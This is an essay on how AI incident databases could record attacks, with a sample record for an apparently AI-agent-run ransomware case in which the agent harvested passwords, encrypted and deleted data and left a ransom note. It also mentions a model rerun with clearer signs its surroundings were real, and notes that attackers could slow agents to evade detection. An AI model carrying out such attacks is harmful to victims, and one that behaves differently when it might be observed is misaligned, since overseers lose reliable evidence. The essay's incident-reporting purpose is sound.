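Eight fields would be enough for a report: who chose the goal, what the AI did, what people did, the outcome, the likely result without AI, the evidence and who has seen it, confidence, and corrections. Confidence works best as a column, with a rating for each of the other fields, because an investigator can be nearly certain about what an agent did while knowing little about who directed it. A record for JadePuffer might look like this.

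| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | A person chose the victim and set the agent to work. **Unknown:** who it was, and what instructions the agent had | Fairly high that a person did |
| What the AI did | An agent searched the first machine for passwords, then encrypted and deleted data on the database server and left a ransom note. **Unknown:** which model it used | High |
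| What people did | Set up the servers behind the attack and supplied the database server's credentials. **Unknown:** whether a person supplied the Bitcoin address | Fairly high |
| Outcome reached | The victim lost data that paying the ransom could not restore. **Unknown:** whether the attacker kept a copy, and whether anyone paid | High for the loss |
| Likely result without AI | **Unknown.** A skilled person could have used the same old techniques more slowly, but this operator may not have had the skill | Low |
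| Evidence and who has seen it | Sysdig captured the attack code and published extracts and indicators of compromise. It did not see the agent's instructions | Does not apply |
| Corrections | 6 July 2026: Clark told CyberScoop that a person chose the victim and set up the servers | Does not apply |

The corrections field should also state what changed. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* points out that Clark's clarification corrected the news coverage but did not contradict Sysdig's original claim.

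The record may need a second correction. In July Sysdig called the attack "the first documented case" of its kind. In late August Clark discussed it on a Microsoft podcast, whose description calls it "one of the first documented cases." Someone may have found an earlier case, or the description's writer may just have been careful. An editor should ask Sysdig before changing the record.

Investigators could fill in most of the fields when they first publish. In his report on the 3AM ransomware attack on schools, Baciu already separated the parts that looked like the work of a person at a keyboard from those that looked like the work of an AI model.

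### Objections to a fuller record

Fuller records mean more work for editors. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* notes that every new incident takes up editors' time and leads to further classification work, so a database has to choose between detail and coverage. The OECD's monitor adds between 10 and 30 entries a day (its methodology page gives conflicting figures), and nobody could investigate all of them by hand. Most don't need it, so editors could reserve the full record for cases in which somebody claims that AI ran an attack or made it possible, and quickly enter "unknown" for any detail they can't establish.

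Secrecy is harder to overcome. Victims don't want publicity, police have trials to protect, and AI companies rarely volunteer information, as Richards and colleagues found. The evidence field can help even when the evidence stays private. With an entry such as "Anthropic has the conversations and nobody outside has seen them", readers can see how far they are relying on one company's word, and no secrets are revealed.

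The field for the likely result without AI could also create false precision. An editor might guess that an attack "probably would have failed", a researcher might turn 500 such guesses into a percentage, and a minister might quote it in a speech. Editors would also disagree with each other. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced such disagreements over harm but did not end them. This objection is largely right, and the honest entry for most attacks will be "unknown". Removing the field would still be worse, because people would go on assuming an answer, as the monitor's software does with "pivotal". Editors should explain their entries in words, which nobody should convert into scores.

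Finally, a detailed record might help attackers. It doesn't need commands or working code, since "an agent encrypted the database" is enough to show what the AI did. Sysdig's public report already contains far more technical detail than such a sentence. The evidence field is riskier, because criminals who learn that investigators recognised an agent by its speed can slow their agents down. Editors could leave such details out of the public version and share them privately with other defenders.

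### Plane crashes and side effects

Good records have helped make commercial aviation safer. According to the AI Incident Database, which took aviation as its model, continual improvement has cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. That rate can be calculated because airlines know how far their passengers fly. There is no agreed way to measure AI use, which can range from asking for a recipe to running an agent for a week.

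Aviation also has specialist teams of investigators behind its public records, which Richards and colleagues contrast with AI databases that have to rely on media reports. The US National Transportation Safety Board can obtain a plane's flight recorders even if the airline doesn't want to share them. It usually publishes the basic facts within weeks and names a probable cause a year or more later, so early readers know that the cause has not yet been determined. AI databases could do the same without new powers by leaving the cause blank in a first entry.

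The comparison has a limit, because airlines and investigators both want to prevent crashes, while an attacker who reads a report on a failed attack may use it to do better. Cybersecurity has dealt with such attackers for decades. Its main public catalogue gives each software flaw its own number, so companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one. If threat reports and news articles quoted a shared incident number, databases would have far fewer duplicates.

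Medicine has the most useful model for recording doubtful causes. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the drug may not be the cause. The World Health Organization's scale for suspected side effects therefore runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with separate categories for cases that lack information. The US Food and Drug Administration warns people who use its database of suspected side effects that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the illness, and that the number of reports can't show how common a side effect is. A similar warning would be useful on every page of an AI incident database.

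Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a rash can sometimes stop the drug and see whether the rash fades. Nobody can rerun a real attack with the AI removed, but a developer can rerun the model under changed conditions. Anthropic did this when it restarted Mythos 5 with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. Such experiments can show why a model acted as it did, but not what a human attacker would have done without it.
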